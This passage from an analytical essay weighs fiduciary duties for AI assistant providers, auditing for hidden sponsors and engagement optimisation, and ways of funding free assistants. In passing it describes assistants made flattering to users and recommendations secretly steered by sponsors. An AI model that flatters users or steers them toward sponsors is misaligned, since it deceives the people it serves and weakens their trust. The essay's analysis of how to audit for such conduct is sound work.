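The third premise is the most open to dispute. In its favour, people tell chatbots about their health and their marriages, and they can't see how the provider trained or instructed the model. Against it, people also use chatbots to write jokes and fix spreadsheets, and most providers have never offered to act as a doctor. A law could attach the duty only to personal advice, though a single conversation often mixes personal advice with other tasks.

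Scholars also disagree about what the duty should require. Balkin wanted online companies to have narrower duties than doctors. The companies could still earn money from advertising, but they could not invite people's trust and then use it against them. Aguirre and colleagues ask for more in their paper on AI loyalty. They call a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent and puts users' interests first. On that view, a provider would be disloyal, even without lying, if it released the less helpful of two versions because that version brought more people back.

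Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They point out that most large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. Under the proposal, directors would also owe loyalty to users, whose interests conflict with those of shareholders if manipulating users is profitable. Doctors don't usually face this problem in the same form, because no professional rule requires them to make money for someone else from their patients.

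Balkin replied that directors must pursue profit within the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, obeying it would no more betray shareholders than obeying pollution laws does. The example of investment advisers supports his reply, since they owe duties to their clients even when shareholders own the firm. Several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people. But this requirement is weaker than a duty of loyalty, and users can't sue to enforce it.

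This reply doesn't answer another of Khan and Pozen's objections. If a company earns its money by holding people's attention and selling it to advertisers, a duty strong enough to protect users would threaten much of its income, and one that spared this income would change little. They also worry that a weak duty would make the business look respectable and distract lawmakers from stronger reforms. Full disclosure can satisfy the existing duty of investment advisers, so a similar duty for AI providers might produce nothing more than a longer consent screen. A useful statute would have to specify which conflicts a provider may not keep even with consent, and its drafters would face the same problem as the SEC in defining them.

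### What an auditor would need to see

An outsider can look for a hidden sponsor by asking an assistant the same question many times. If the assistant should recommend option A half the time but does so 60% of the time, about 200 answers give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Engagement optimisation is harder to find from outside, because it favours no particular product. An auditor might notice that an assistant flatters people or asks too many questions, but could not tell whether the provider had rewarded this behaviour or it was an accident. To find out, the auditor would need three kinds of internal record.

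The reward definitions would show what the provider trained the model to do. The auditor would need more than the name of each reward, because one called "quality" might come from a model that predicts whether users will send another message, as Chai's did. The auditor would also need the data behind each reward, its weight in the total and the history of changes. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flattering to users, combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately.

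The release criteria would show how the company chose between finished versions. They should list the minimum standards, who can overrule them and which targets affect those people's pay. The company may not follow its written criteria, so the auditor would also need the A/B test results, including those for rejected versions.

Most of these results would be uninformative, because a version that is both more helpful and more popular would be released under any rule. The useful cases are those in which the more helpful version drew fewer return visits. Suppose an auditor finds 20 such cases, and the company released the version with more return visits in 17 of them. If the company had been equally likely to choose either version, it would have done so in 17 or more cases only about 0.13% of the time. This would be good evidence that the company gives return visits more weight than helpfulness,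 regardless of its written criteria. The size of each difference also matters, since a company might reasonably accept a tiny loss of helpfulness for a large gain in something else.

Averages could hide serious harm to a small group, such as the 2% of simulated therapy clients. An auditor should therefore also see results for the heaviest users and for people who show signs of dependence, with protections for their privacy.

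The SEC's proposal contained some of the necessary rules. It would have required firms to keep records of how they complied, according to the SEC chair's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*. The SEC also asked whether outside analysts should need a licence, or independence from both the developer and the firm. Record-keeping requirements would matter for AI assistants too, because auditors would have little to examine if a company never wrote down why it chose a version.

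### Who pays for free assistants

The strictest remedy would be to ban advertising in assistants. The best argument against a ban is that advertising funds access for people who can't or won't pay. Even ChatGPT's cheapest paid plan costs $96 a year in the United States, and many people who would gain most from advice on a debt or a tenancy can't afford a professional either, so a ban might leave them with no adviser instead of one with a conflict of interest.

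The earlier calculation can be extended to compare these outcomes. An honest adviser identifies the better of two products 80% of the time, and someone who guesses without advice is right 50% of the time. If sponsors dictate a quarter of a free assistant's recommendations, its users are right 72.5% of the time. That is 7.5 percentage points worse for people who would otherwise have paid for an honest assistant, and 22.5 points better for people who would have gone without advice. The free assistant therefore does more good than harm if more than a quarter of its users would otherwise have had no adviser.

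This calculation ignores the higher prices that sponsors may charge, and it assumes that people without an assistant know nothing. But it also assumes that sponsors control some of the answers. If the provider really keeps advertisements out of the answers, free users get the honest 80% and lose only some time and attention. The argument for free access therefore supports separate advertising much more strongly than sponsored recommendations, and it does not support rewarding a model for keeping people in conversation.

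Subscriptions remove the advertiser but leave other conflicts. The provider still gains when people renew, whether because the assistant is useful or because they have come to depend on it. Unlike advertising, a flat fee also makes subscribers who rarely ask anything the most profitable, because the provider pays for the computing power each answer uses. The provider may therefore be tempted to give shorter answers or use a cheaper model. In finance, too, different ways of paying advisers create different conflicts. The SEC observes that a broker who earns commissions gains from frequent trading, while an adviser who charges a percentage of a client's assets gains from moving money out of a retirement account that may suit the client better.

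A subscription doesn't rule out other income either. ChatGPT Go subscribers may see advertisements, and a provider could charge a monthly fee and still take a commission on purchases. If only the more expensive plans are free of advertising, providers will have the most to gain from bad purchases by the people who can least afford them. A university or government could pay for an assistant instead, as the German university did for its students and staff. The institution would have less reason to sell its users anything, but if it bought the model from a commercial developer, they would still depend on how that developer had trained it.
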